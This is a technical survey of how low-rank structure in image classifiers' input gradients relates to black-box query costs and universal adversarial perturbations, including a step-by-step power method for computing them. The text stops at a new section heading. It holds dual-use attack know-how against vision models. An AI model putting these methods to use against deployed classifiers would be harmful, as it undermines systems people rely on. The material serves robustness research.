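# Low-rank structure of input gradients and the dimensionality of adversarial subspaces

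## Input gradients, black-box queries and the different meanings of "dimension"

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. For image classifiers, the alteration is often too faint for a person to see. Most methods of finding one follow the input gradient, which is the vector of derivatives of the model's loss or score with respect to each input value, such as each pixel. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute this vector exactly, but one who can only submit images and read the outputs has to estimate it. Estimating each derivative separately would take about as many queries as the image has values, which is thousands or hundreds of thousands. The best current attacks need a few hundred queries or fewer. One explanation is that the gradients at different images lie mostly along a few shared directions, so an attacker would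 have far fewer quantities to estimate. The evidence for this consists of several different measurements called "dimension" or "rank", some of which are much more relevant than others.

### The gradient as a direction of attack

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, so d = 3,072. Images from ImageNet, a larger benchmark with 1,000 classes, usually enter a network at 224 by 224 pixels, so d = 150,528. The network computes one score per class from these numbers and predicts the class with the highest score. The loss L is a single number that grows as the model's probability for the correct class falls.

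The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two leading classes tie. For a given image x, the boundary distance r* is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and the boundary normal is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary at the point nearest to x. The attacker's budget ε is the largest perturbation allowed in a stated norm, usually ℓ2 (ordinary length) or ℓ∞ (the largest change to any single value).

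Write g for the input gradient at x. For a small perturbation r,

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + g · r.

Among all perturbations r of length ε, the product g · r is largest when r points along g, where it equals ε‖g‖. At an angle θ to the gradient, the product falls to ε‖g‖ cos θ. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes the gradient step as the unique optimal direction under a first-order approximation. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best step instead moves every value by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. A random direction increases g · r much less, because its cosine with g is typically about 1/√d in size, or 1/55 on CIFAR-10 and 1/388 on ImageNet. The approximation holds only close to x, so stronger attacks, commonly projected gradient descent (PGD), take several small steps and recompute the gradient at each.

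### The cost of estimating a gradient from outside

In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals and learns about them by submitting inputs, each of which counts as one query. The model returns class scores in a score-based attack and only the predicted class in a label-only attack.

Scores are enough to measure a slope. The attacker moves a small step δ along some unit direction v and compares the loss before and after:

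g · v ≈ [L(x + δv) − L(x)] / δ.

Repeating this along every pixel axis recovers every entry of g and takes d + 1 queries, including one for the unaltered image. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) calculated that this comes to 268,204 queries for Inception v3, an ImageNet network that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. Measuring on both sides of x takes 2d queries, hence the figure of 536,406 in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). Both figures are for one gradient, at one step of the attack.

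Real attacks need far fewer queries. Ilyas and colleagues found that an existing attack on Inception v3, which probes random directions, took an average of 1,735 queries under an ℓ∞ budget and 2,938 under an ℓ2 budget. Their own method reduced these averages to 1,117 and 1,858 by assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar derivatives and that the gradient changes little between steps. The averages include only attacks that succeeded within 10,000 queries, and the older attack failed on 22% of images under the ℓ∞ budget and 34% under the ℓ2 budget.

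Black-box attacks have since come to need far fewer queries. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) ran the Square attack, a random search that alters square patches and keeps each change that reduces the top class's lead. On undefended networks under an ℓ∞ bound, it took an average of 134 queries on ImageNet and 112 on CIFAR-10, and it succeeded on more than 99% of images within a limit of 1,000 queries. The two averages are nearly equal although d is 49 times larger on ImageNet. The comparison somewhat favors the attack on larger images, because the same ℓ∞ bound allows a perturbation whose Euclidean length grows with √d, but the number of queries is clearly not proportional to d. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that label-only attacks need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for the strongest score-based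 attacks.

Part of the reduction in queries need not depend on shared directions, because an attacker doesn't need an accurate gradient. Ilyas and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images and gave a single-step ℓ∞ attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's entries and random signs for the rest. The attack still changed the classification of more than 60% of the images. Random probing relies on this tolerance for error. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which attacks text-recognition models, gives the number of queries per step as 2q for q random directions, compared with 2d for probing one axis at a time. For a fixed q, the number of queries doesn't depend on d, but the estimate gets worse as d grows. On average, q random directions capture a fraction q/d of the gradient's squared length, so 100 of them on an ImageNet image give an estimate whose cosine with the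 true gradient is about 0.026. An attacker who knew a k-dimensional subspace containing all the gradients could estimate one with k + 1 queries instead of d + 1.

### Singular values and effective rank

To find out whether gradients share directions, one computes them at n images, scales each to length one and makes them the columns of a matrix. The largest singular value corresponds to the direction along which the columns have the most total squared length, the second largest to the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The squared singular values divided by n are the eigenvalues of the gradient covariance, which is the average over images of the unit gradient's outer product with itself. These eigenvalues sum to one. The captured share s of a subspace is the fraction of the gradients' squared length that lies inside it. For the subspace spanned by the top k eigenvectors,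 s is the sum of the top k eigenvalues. For a random k-dimensional subspace, drawn without knowledge of the model, s averages k/d.

Ordinary rank counts every eigenvalue above zero, however small, so it can be the same for gradients that nearly agree and gradients that are orthogonal. For example, the unit gradients (0.99, 0.14, 0), (0.99, −0.07, 0.12) and (0.99, −0.07, −0.12) nearly agree, with an angle of about 14 degrees between each pair. Their singular values are 1.71, 0.17 and 0.17, and the eigenvalues of their covariance are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. For the orthogonal gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the singular values are all 1 and the eigenvalues are all 1/3. Both sets have rank three.

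The participation ratio does separate them. For eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

which comes to 1.04 for the nearly parallel gradients and exactly 3 for the orthogonal ones. "Effective rank" will mean this ratio throughout. It equals n when n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and otherwise falls below the rank, so that *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) calls it a "softer" lower bound on rank. Some authors use the name "effective rank" for a different formula, due to Roy and Vetterli, that takes the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the entropy version is never the smaller of the two; for the nearly parallel gradients it is 1.12.

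A low participation ratio can be misleading if the spectrum has a long tail. For example, if one direction holds half of the squared length and a thousand others share the other half equally, the ratio is about 4. Yet an attacker confined to the best four directions would capture barely more than half of the squared length. It therefore helps to report the share captured by the top k directions, for a stated k, alongside the ratio.

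Subtracting the mean first also changes the answer. In the example above, the nearly parallel gradients have almost all their length in their mean. Subtracting it leaves a small, even scatter in two dimensions, with a participation ratio of 2. The orthogonal gradients also give 2 after the same subtraction, so the participation ratio no longer distinguishes the two sets. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how alike language models' answers are, points out that in general centred measures describe the shape of the spread and leave out the shared mean direction. That direction is the useful part for an attacker, so the uncentred covariance is the natural choice for gradients.

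### Five quantities

**Jacobian rank at one image.** The Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of the separate class scores. With C classes, its rank is at most C, which is 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to prove that adversarial perturbations are low-rank. To first order, the smallest perturbation that makes a rival class's score equal the correct class's is a multiple of the difference between their two rows, and every step of a gradient attack is a combination of rows. The argument is sound, but the bound holds for any differentiable classifier with C outputs, regardless of what it has learned. The Jacobian at the next image, or even at the next step of the same attack, may span C entirely different dimensions.

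**Effective rank of gradients across images.** This rank is low when the gradients at different images have directions in common. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) collected the boundary normals at many images into a matrix and compared its singular values with those of a matrix of random unit vectors. Other papers use gradients taken at the images themselves, which agree with the boundary normals where the model is close to linear between image and boundary. If the effective rank is low, a single perturbation may change the predicted class of most images. Such a perturbation is called universal, and its fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class it changes. An attacker might also learn the shared directions from their own reference model and search only along those.

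**Number of orthogonal adversarial directions at one image.** An adversarial subspace is a set of directions at an image along which perturbations within the budget change the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues estimated its size by counting mutually perpendicular perturbations that each succeed alone. They proved that at most min(⌊1/α²⌋, d) orthogonal unit vectors can each have a cosine of at least α with a given gradient. The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions sum to at most one, so k of them can all reach α² only if kα² ≤ 1. Perpendicular vectors that all make the same angle with the gradient can attain this limit. The count depends on how closely a perturbation must align with the gradient to succeed, and it involves only one gradient.

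**Dimension of the region assigned to a class.** In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) looked for the lowest-dimensional random slice of input space in which optimisation could reliably find an input of the chosen class. A lower slice dimension means a higher-dimensional region. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) sampled inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence and computed a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072. The formula is the same as for gradients, but it is applied to images with their mean subtracted. The region can have a dimension near the maximum even when the gradients have an effective rank near one.

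**Matrix rank of a single perturbation.** A perturbation of one colour channel is a matrix, say 224 by 224, with a rank between 1 and 224. In *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024) restricted this rank to 10% of its maximum and still reduced a standard ImageNet network's accuracy to 1.7%, against 0.3% for unrestricted PGD. The restriction weakened the attack more on an adversarially trained model, which is trained on perturbed inputs so that small perturbations change its predictions less often. That model's accuracy was 45.5% with the restriction and 39.9% without it. Liu and colleagues report the same kind of measurement alongside their Jacobian proof, and call both "low-rank". Their attacks had a median length of 2.44 when reconstructed from only the top 20% of singular values, against 2.27 for the originals.

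These results concern how compactly one perturbation can be stored. Shuffling the pixels of every image by the same fixed rule, and adapting the classifier to match, would leave the other four quantities unchanged but could completely change the matrix rank. Low-rank matrices also do not form a small subspace. The sum of two generally has a higher rank, and a 224 by 224 matrix of rank 45, about a fifth of the maximum, still has about 18,000 free parameters.

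### A linear classifier

These quantities can differ greatly even for a linear classifier. Suppose a two-class model predicts by the sign of f(x) = w · x − b, so that its decision boundary is a hyperplane. The gradient of f is w at every input, so the matrix of boundary normals has rank one, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note.

An image with f(x) > 0 lies at distance r* = f(x)/‖w‖ from the boundary. A perturbation of length ε reaches the boundary if its component along −w is at least r*, so its cosine with −w must be at least r*/ε. By the lemma of Tramèr and colleagues, the number of orthogonal adversarial directions is min(⌊(ε/r*)²⌋, d). In four dimensions, let w = (1, 1, 1, 1) and ε = 2r*. Each coordinate axis has a cosine of ½ with w, so lowering any one of the four inputs by ε moves the image exactly r* towards the boundary. The model therefore has four orthogonal adversarial directions,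 although it has only one gradient direction. If ε = 10r* and the input has at least 100 dimensions, there are 100 orthogonal adversarial directions.

Another example in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) shows the opposite combination. The classifier's negative region is a ball of radius R, with f(x) = (‖x‖² − R²)/2. Its gradient at x is x itself, so images scattered evenly around the ball have gradients in every direction.

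| Quantity | Linear classifier | Ball, attacked from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian rank at one image | 1 | 1 |
| Effective rank of gradients across images | 1 | d, for evenly scattered images |
| Orthogonal adversarial directions at one image | min(⌊(ε/r*)²⌋, d) | no more than for the linear classifier at the same ε and r* |
| Dimension of the region assigned to a class | d | d |
| Matrix rank of the smallest perturbation | that of w arranged as a picture | that of x arranged as a picture |

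The entry for the ball's adversarial directions follows from the ball's shape. The ball lies entirely beyond the plane tangent to it at the point nearest the image, so any perturbation that enters the ball has crossed that plane.

Adversarial directions can be numerous yet hard to find by chance. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, ImageNet-sized inputs and a perturbation budget of ten times the distance to the boundary, a hundred mutually perpendicular directions succeed. Each needs a cosine of at least 0.1 with −w, about 39 times what a random direction typically has, so random guessing would almost never find one. But an attacker who had estimated w at one image could reuse it on every other image. Dohmatob and colleagues similarly point out that moving within a subspace perpendicular to the gradient brings the image no closer to a flat boundary, however many dimensions the subspace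 has.

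## Singular-value spectra of gradients across images

Unlike a linear classifier's gradient, a neural network's gradient changes from one image to the next, so how similar the gradients are across images has to be measured. In published measurements on standard networks, the singular values of the gradient matrix fall quickly, but the papers give the spectra only as plots and do not state what share of the total any given number of directions captures.

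### Boundary normals of an ImageNet network

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made such a measurement on CaffeNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet. For each of n validation images they computed the smallest perturbation r(x) that changes the predicted class and divided it by its length to get the boundary normal. The normals are the columns of the matrix

N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖, …, r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ].

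The singular values of N decayed quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors decayed slowly. The paper concludes that a subspace of dimension far below d contains most of the boundary normals near natural images.

Nearly any regularity in the gradients makes their singular values decay faster than those of random vectors, so a faster decay is weak evidence of low-rank structure. The singular values of n random unit columns in d dimensions lie roughly between 1 − √(n/d) and 1 + √(n/d). With 1,000 columns and d = 150,528, they run from 1.08 down to 0.92, which is almost flat. If the derivatives were equal within each block of four by four pixels and otherwise random, all gradients would lie in a subspace of 9,408 dimensions, and the singular values would run from about 1.33 down to 0.67.

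Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors of N. The average ImageNet image has a length of about 50,000, so the vector was about 4% as long. Adding it to images that they had not used to compute N changed the predicted class of nearly 38% of them. A random vector of the same length from the whole input space fooled the classifier on 10%, and their optimised universal perturbation did so on 85%. The leading singular vectors from one set of images therefore also help fool the classifier on other images, which a spectrum from a single set can't show.

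It's harder to infer how much of the normals' squared length the 100 directions capture. The paper puts √d times the boundary distance at about 20,000 for most images, which makes r* about 52. A perturbation of length 2,000 then needs a cosine of only 0.026 with the boundary normal. If every normal has a share s of its squared length in the subspace, a random vector from the subspace typically has a cosine of √(s/100) with it. For flat boundaries at this distance, the expected fooling rates are:

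| Captured share s of the 100 directions | Expected fooling rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 21% |

The rate can't exceed 50% in this calculation, because a random vector points away from the boundary half of the time. The calculation is crude, since it predicts that a random vector from the whole space would fool almost no images. The measured rate was 10%, presumably because some images lie much closer to a boundary than others. If a tenth of the images change class under almost any perturbation of this length, the rate for the rest must be about 31% to give 38% overall, which corresponds to s of about 0.27. So the test shows that the 100 directions are far better than random ones, but the 38% isn't enough to show that the subspace contains most of the normals, because most of the squared length could still lie outside it.

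### Similar decay on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Boundary normals take an iterative search to compute, and later work checked whether directions that are easier to compute have similar spectra. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, compared three kinds of direction for a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10: the loss gradient, its sign (the direction of the fast gradient sign method, FGSM), and the output of DeepFool, an algorithm that approximates the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. They scaled every vector to length one, did not subtract the mean, and found that the singular values dropped in a similar way for all three.

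This similarity helps in interpreting an earlier result on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel handwritten digits, because that study used only FGSM perturbations. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) built a matrix with these perturbations as columns and found that its singular values decayed quickly. Random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors, within the attack's ℓ∞ bound, fooled the classifier on 36% of images on average. They put the rate for an ordinary random perturbation at 8–10%. As in the CaffeNet test, they computed the singular vectors and the fooling rate on separate images.

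Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurement on an adversarially trained model. Its singular values decreased more slowly, and random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled only 1.7% of images. They took both results as evidence that the model's adversarial directions are not shared. The slower decay is better evidence, because the low fooling rate could have another cause. Adversarial training is meant to move the decision boundary away from the images, which would make a perturbation of fixed size fool fewer of them even if the gradients shared as many directions as before.

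### The number of images

A matrix with n columns has at most n nonzero singular values, so a small sample can make gradients look low-dimensional when they are not. The size of this effect follows from an identity. If u₁, …, uₙ are the unit gradients, the eigenvalues of their uncentred covariance sum to one, and the squares of the eigenvalues sum to the average of (uᵢ · uⱼ)² over all pairs, including each gradient paired with itself. Writing c² for the mean squared cosine between gradients at different images,

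participation ratio = n / (1 + (n − 1)c²).

As n grows, the ratio approaches 1/c². The effective rank over all images is therefore the reciprocal of the mean squared cosine between the gradients at two images. For instance, an effective rank of 20 means that the cosine between two gradients typically has a magnitude of about 0.22.

The identity also implies that comparing two sample sizes can distinguish a real limit on effective rank from a cap imposed by the sample. If the true effective rank is 20, a sample of 500 images gives 19.3 and a sample of 10,000 gives 19.96. If it is 2,000, the same samples give 400 and 1,667. Kamath and colleagues plotted their CIFAR-10 spectra for 500 and 10,000 test images and described the trend as similar. This suggests that the decay is not merely an effect of the small sample, although they give no effective rank for either sample.

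They also proved a bound on how many images it takes to find the leading direction. Let λ₁ be the largest eigenvalue of the uncentred covariance M, and suppose that the second is smaller by at least γλ₁. For any ε below γ, a sample of order

(1/λ₁) · log d / ε²

images gives, with constant probability, a leading eigenvector within distance ε/γ of the true one. (Here ε is a tolerance, not an attack budget.) The quantity 1/λ₁ is another measure of dimension and never exceeds the participation ratio. The required number of images grows only with the logarithm of d, so one strongly shared direction is cheap to find even for large images. Kamath and colleagues note that the bound is weaker than what they observed, meaning that fewer images were enough in practice.

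Finding many directions is less reliable because the leading singular vectors partly fit the particular images in the sample. For example, the top 100 singular directions of 1,000 random unit vectors in 150,528 dimensions capture about 11% of those vectors' squared length, but only 0.07% of the squared length of new random vectors. The share of squared gradient length that singular directions capture is therefore meaningful only when measured on held-out images.

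### The mean direction and untrained networks

Whether the mean gradient was subtracted also matters. Dohmatob and colleagues computed eigenvalue histograms for small two-class networks, using 1,000 unit gradients for each histogram. They used a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, first with random weights and then with only its output layer trained, and a fully trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. The main text describes the MNIST task as telling the digits 0 and 8 apart, but the appendix to the published version describes ten tasks of one digit against the rest. For each model, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others.

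The formula for these histograms subtracts the mean gradient, but Dohmatob and colleagues also give an uncentred version in an appendix, and their theorem about the captured share requires that version. They took gradients only at images on the positive side of the boundary. For a linear classifier, these gradients all equal w, so subtracting the mean makes every eigenvalue zero. If the sample instead contained loss gradients from equal numbers of images in each class, half would be w and half −w, so the mean would be zero and subtracting it would change nothing.

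The uncentred covariance is the centred covariance plus the outer product of the mean with itself. Subtracting the mean can therefore only lower a subspace's measured share, unless the remaining eigenvalues are rescaled to sum to one. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), which studies gradients with respect to language models' hidden activations, avoids this problem by keeping the mean. It lists each direction's fraction of the squared magnitude until the total reaches 95%. The same format would work well for image gradients.

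A large first eigenvalue need not be a product of training, as the randomly weighted network illustrates. Its output is

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x),

so its gradient is the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the hidden units that are active at x. All gradients lie in the span of the 100 weight vectors, which limits the rank to 100 out of 784 dimensions whatever the weights are. On the random inputs that Dohmatob and colleagues used, each unit is active about half of the time, and any two inputs share about a quarter of the units. The gradients at two inputs therefore have a cosine of about 1/2. By the identity above, the uncentred effective rank is about 4, although the network has learned nothing. The mean direction holds about half of the squared length.

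The calculation covers only one hidden layer and symmetric random inputs, and deeper networks on photographs may behave differently. But it shows that random unit vectors are a poor baseline for judging what training contributes. An untrained network of the same architecture would be a better baseline, but the CaffeNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST spectra described earlier were not compared with one. An attacker who can find a shared direction can use it regardless of its origin.

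### Pooling the classes

With more than two classes, even a linear model has many boundary normals. If class i has weight vector wᵢ, the boundary between classes i and j is perpendicular to wⱼ − wᵢ. Suppose the C weight vectors are perpendicular to one another and equally long, and all pairs of classes occur equally often. The pooled normals then have an effective rank of C − 1, which is 9 for MNIST or CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. The normals for a single class i have an effective rank of only 3 with ten classes and about 4 with a thousand, because they all share the term −wᵢ.

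Pooling can therefore hide directions that images of the same class share. A black-box attacker normally learns an image's predicted class from the first query, so the spectrum for that class may be more relevant than the pooled one. The published spectra don't show how much this matters in trained multi-class networks. Gupta and colleagues pooled the perturbations of all ten digits in one matrix. They also computed a separate universal perturbation for each class directly from the network's weights, and the one for the digit 0 had a high cosine similarity with the first few pooled singular vectors.

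Another of their measurements suggests that the linear picture fits the MNIST network fairly well. They interpolated between images and adversarial versions of them to find points on the boundaries between pairs of classes, then fitted a hyperplane to each boundary. For 38 of the 81 boundaries, the predicted R² was at least 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). A network with ten classes and mostly flat boundaries would have about nine leading directions, so its singular values should drop quickly. For the adversarially trained model, no boundary reached 0.9, and most R² values were close to zero.

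### Fast decay with a heavy tail

A singular-value curve can fall steeply and still leave most of the squared length in its tail. Suppose the i-th singular value is proportional to 1/√i. The hundredth is then a tenth of the first, which looks like a sharp drop on a plot. The eigenvalues are proportional to 1/i, and for CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions the participation ratio is 45. The top 45 directions capture only 51% of the squared length, the top 100 capture 60%, and reaching 90% takes about 1,300. For ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, the top 100 capture only 41%.

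Measurements in related settings have found heavy tails, which a plot of the first few components would barely show. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied principal component analysis to the changes that adversarial perturbations cause in the hidden layers of several convolutional networks. Explaining half of the variance took between 0.3% and 11.5% of the components, depending on the model and the attack, and explaining 90% took between 7.6% and 58.3%. In the selected layers with 512 filters, explaining 99% took between 66.9% and 91.5%.

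*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compares adversarial perturbations with the principal components of the data. Most of the perturbations did not lie along the components with the highest variance. The lowest components each contributed little, but they were so numerous that together they made up a large share. These components come from images instead of gradients, so the result doesn't give the tail of a gradient spectrum. It is evidence against assuming that the main directions of variation in the images are also the main directions of attack.

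Exact rank is not useful for describing a spectrum with a tail of small singular values, because it counts every nonzero value equally. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) built a matrix of MNIST gradients with one row for each of the 60,000 training images. In practice the matrix had full rank on the 784-dimensional input space, although many MNIST pixels are always zero.

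A heavy tail matters less to an attacker than to someone claiming that a small subspace contains the gradients. If a subspace holds a share s of a gradient's squared length, the best direction in it has a cosine of √s with the gradient. To first order, an attack confined to the subspace therefore needs a perturbation 1/√s times as long as an unrestricted attack does. With s = 0.41, the perturbation is about 1.6 times as long, which many attackers would accept in order to search 100 dimensions instead of 150,528.

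### Recent measurements on larger networks

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published spectra for a much wider range of networks, but these spectra describe individual images rather than directions that images share. The ImageNet models were a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, and another ResNet-50 classified birds from the CUB-200 dataset. In each setting, the researchers attacked 1,000 random images with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for a small successful perturbation. They treated each colour channel of an image as a matrix and computed the relative change in each of its singular values after the attack. About 70% of the changes were close to zero on ImageNet and about 80% on CUB-200. The changes clustered more tightly around zero for the adversarially trained model.

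Each of these singular values comes from a single image. Two images could show the same pattern of changes in singular values even if their perturbations were perpendicular, so the histograms contain no information about the effective rank of gradients across images. Liu and colleagues suggest that perturbations for CUB-200 may be more alike because models that classify only birds rely on fewer features. This is reasonable, and one could test it by computing the singular values of a matrix of perturbations from many bird images.

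The histograms are also an indirect measure of the rank of a single perturbation. Multiplying an image matrix by a rotation matrix leaves all its singular values unchanged, but the difference between the original and the product can have full rank. No singular value can change by more than the perturbation's largest singular value, so a small perturbation barely changes an image's large singular values in relative terms. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) illustrates this with an image whose first few singular values were much larger than the rest. An attack caused large relative changes only from about the fifth singular value on. The number of changes that count as close to zero therefore depends on the perturbation's size as well as its rank. Liu and colleagues also report a reconstruction from the top 20% of singular values, which tests the perturbation's own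 rank more directly.

No spectrum of pixel gradients pooled across images appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026 for vision transformers or for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Other published spectra are easy to mistake for one. For example, *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) plots singular values for the layers of several ImageNet networks, but these values measure how strongly a hidden layer responds to a change in the input.

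The closest recent figures for transformers come from *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026), which measures how a model's outputs respond to changes in its internal features. For a version of Depth-Anything, a model that estimates depth from a photograph, the top 20 directions captured at least 96% of the response, and the effective rank, as the paper defines it, was about 4. These figures average spectra computed separately for 50 ImageNet images, so the top 20 directions may differ between images. For VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes, the effective rank at the input to its output heads was 282. Given this range, the decay in CaffeNet's boundary normals may not carry over to transformers.

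## Universal perturbations computed from shared directions

A spectrum can show that gradients at different images overlap. Finding out whether the overlap matters for predictions takes an intervention: compute a shared direction from some images, add it to new ones and count how many change class. Random vectors from the span of CaffeNet's top 100 singular vectors did this to 38% of images. Later methods compute one direction that should have as large an effect as possible. Most of them look for a vector v that maximises

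Σⱼ ‖J(xⱼ)v‖_q^q subject to ‖v‖_p = 1,

where the xⱼ are sample images and J(x) is the Jacobian of some output of the network. The norm p comes from the attacker's budget, and a larger q gives more weight to the outputs that v changes most. The main difference between the methods is the output they use, which can be a hidden layer or the loss itself.

### Singular vectors of hidden layers

In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Valentin Khrulkov and Ivan Oseledets chose a hidden layer, expecting a large change there to carry through to the predicted class. They stack the layer's Jacobians at all sample images into one matrix J and call the maximising v its (p, q)-singular vector. Their power method approximates it as follows:

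1. Start from an arbitrary vector v in image space.
2. Compute y = Jv, the first-order change in the hidden layer at every sample image.
3. Replace each entry of y by sign(y)|y|^(q−1).
4. Multiply the result by the transpose of J, which gives a vector in image space again.
5. Apply the operation of step 3 with p′ in place of q, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1, then rescale to unit p-norm and return to step 2.

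With p = q = 2, this is the standard power method for the leading singular vector. Under an ℓ∞ budget, p′ is 1, so step 5 keeps only the signs and the final perturbation changes every pixel value by the full budget. For 64 images and one layer of the convolutional network VGG-19, J would take up about 30 terabytes. The method never builds J, because automatic differentiation can compute the two products directly.

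The power method may stop at a suboptimal vector. For example, let J have the rows (3, 1) and (2, −1), with p = ∞ and q = 2. Starting from v = (1, 1), Jv = (4, 1) and JᵀJv = (14, 3), whose signs are again (1, 1), so the method stays there. Starting from v = (1, −1), Jv = (2, 3) and JᵀJv = (12, −1), so the method stays at (1, −1). The objective is 17 at the first vector and only 13 at the second.

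Khrulkov and Oseledets used 64 ImageNet images, q = 10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. On the 50,000 validation images, the perturbation from the best layer fooled VGG-19 on 60%, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. With only 16 images, the rate on VGG-19 was 56%. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needs about 3,000 images to reach a similar rate, but with 10,000 images and the same budget it reaches 78% on VGG-19.

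A hidden layer's Jacobian is not a loss gradient, although the two are related. If h is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden layer, the input gradient is g = Jᵀh at each image, so

g · v = h · (Jv).

A vector v can therefore change the hidden layer greatly but leave the loss unchanged to first order, if the change is perpendicular to h. The transfer results suggest that the strongest hidden response is an imperfect guide to what fools a network. VGG-19's perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet-50 on 47%, in both cases more than the network's own perturbation did. The fooling rates are thus evidence that early layers respond to certain directions on most images, but only indirect evidence that loss gradients share directions.

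### Leading directions of the loss gradient

With the loss as the output, each Jacobian is a single row, the input gradient. For p = q = 2, the best v is the leading eigenvector of

C = average of ∇L(x) ∇L(x)ᵀ.

C is the uncentred covariance of the gradients without scaling them to unit length, so images with larger gradients contribute more to it. Its first few eigenvectors span the active subspace, a term from uncertainty quantification, and the sum of their eigenvalues is the average squared length of the gradient's projection onto this subspace.

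In *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019) illustrate how an active subspace differs from the principal components of the images. Their example is f(x) = x₁ − x₂ − 1, with inputs spread evenly over the unit square. The leading eigenvector of the inputs' uncentred covariance is (1, 1)/√2, and moving along it leaves f unchanged. The active direction, along which f changes fastest, is (1, −1)/√2.

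Their attack builds the perturbation iteratively. At each step, it recomputes gradients at the perturbed inputs for the images that the current perturbation fails to fool, and finds the new leading eigenvector. It tries steps in both directions along this eigenvector, keeps one that raises the fooling rate, and shrinks the total perturbation if it exceeds the budget. The final perturbation therefore combines many leading directions, most of them computed at perturbed inputs rather than at the original images.

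Cui and colleagues' abstract reports a gain of around 20% over the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which they stopped after ten iterations. On test images from all classes, the gain was 24.2 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 15 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR-10. Random vectors of the same length fooled 12.3% of images on Fashion-MNIST, 17.0% on CIFAR-10 and 52.0% on CIFAR-100, so the attack's 83.5% on CIFAR-100 is less impressive than its 73.3% on Fashion-MNIST.

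When they computed and tested the perturbation on CIFAR-10's automobile class alone, the fooling rate rose from 74.9% to 84.5%, even though random vectors had a lower fooling rate on that class than on all ten. This fits the earlier point that pooling classes can hide directions that images of one class share.

Kamath and colleagues tested a single shared direction more directly. They built a matrix of unit attack directions, as they did for their CIFAR-10 spectra, but from only 64 images. They then used the matrix's top singular vector as the universal perturbation, without further updates.

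On ImageNet, a gradient-based vector computed from 64 images, with 7.1% of the average image's length, fooled VGG-16 on 19% of images, VGG-19 on 21% and ResNet-50 on 16%. At twice that length, the rates were 34%, 38% and 28%. The paper calls these rates comparable to the state of the art, but they are comparable only when the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues is also limited to 64 images. With 10,000 images and an ℓ2 budget of 4% of the average image length, that algorithm fooled VGG-19 on 84.5% of validation images.

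The two papers' percentages of image length are not quite comparable. Kamath and colleagues report an average length of 450, but pixel values between 0 and 1 would allow at most 388, so they must have measured it on standardised pixels. With the usual ImageNet standard deviations, their 7.1% is a length of about 1,800 on the 0–255 scale, close to the 2,000 of the older work. A difference in perturbation size therefore does not explain the gap between about 20% and 84.5%.

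The leading direction is easy to find, but it is a much weaker universal perturbation than the best one known. More images would probably not close the gap, because singular vectors computed from 128 or 1,024 images did no better than those from 64.

### Large changes to a few pixels

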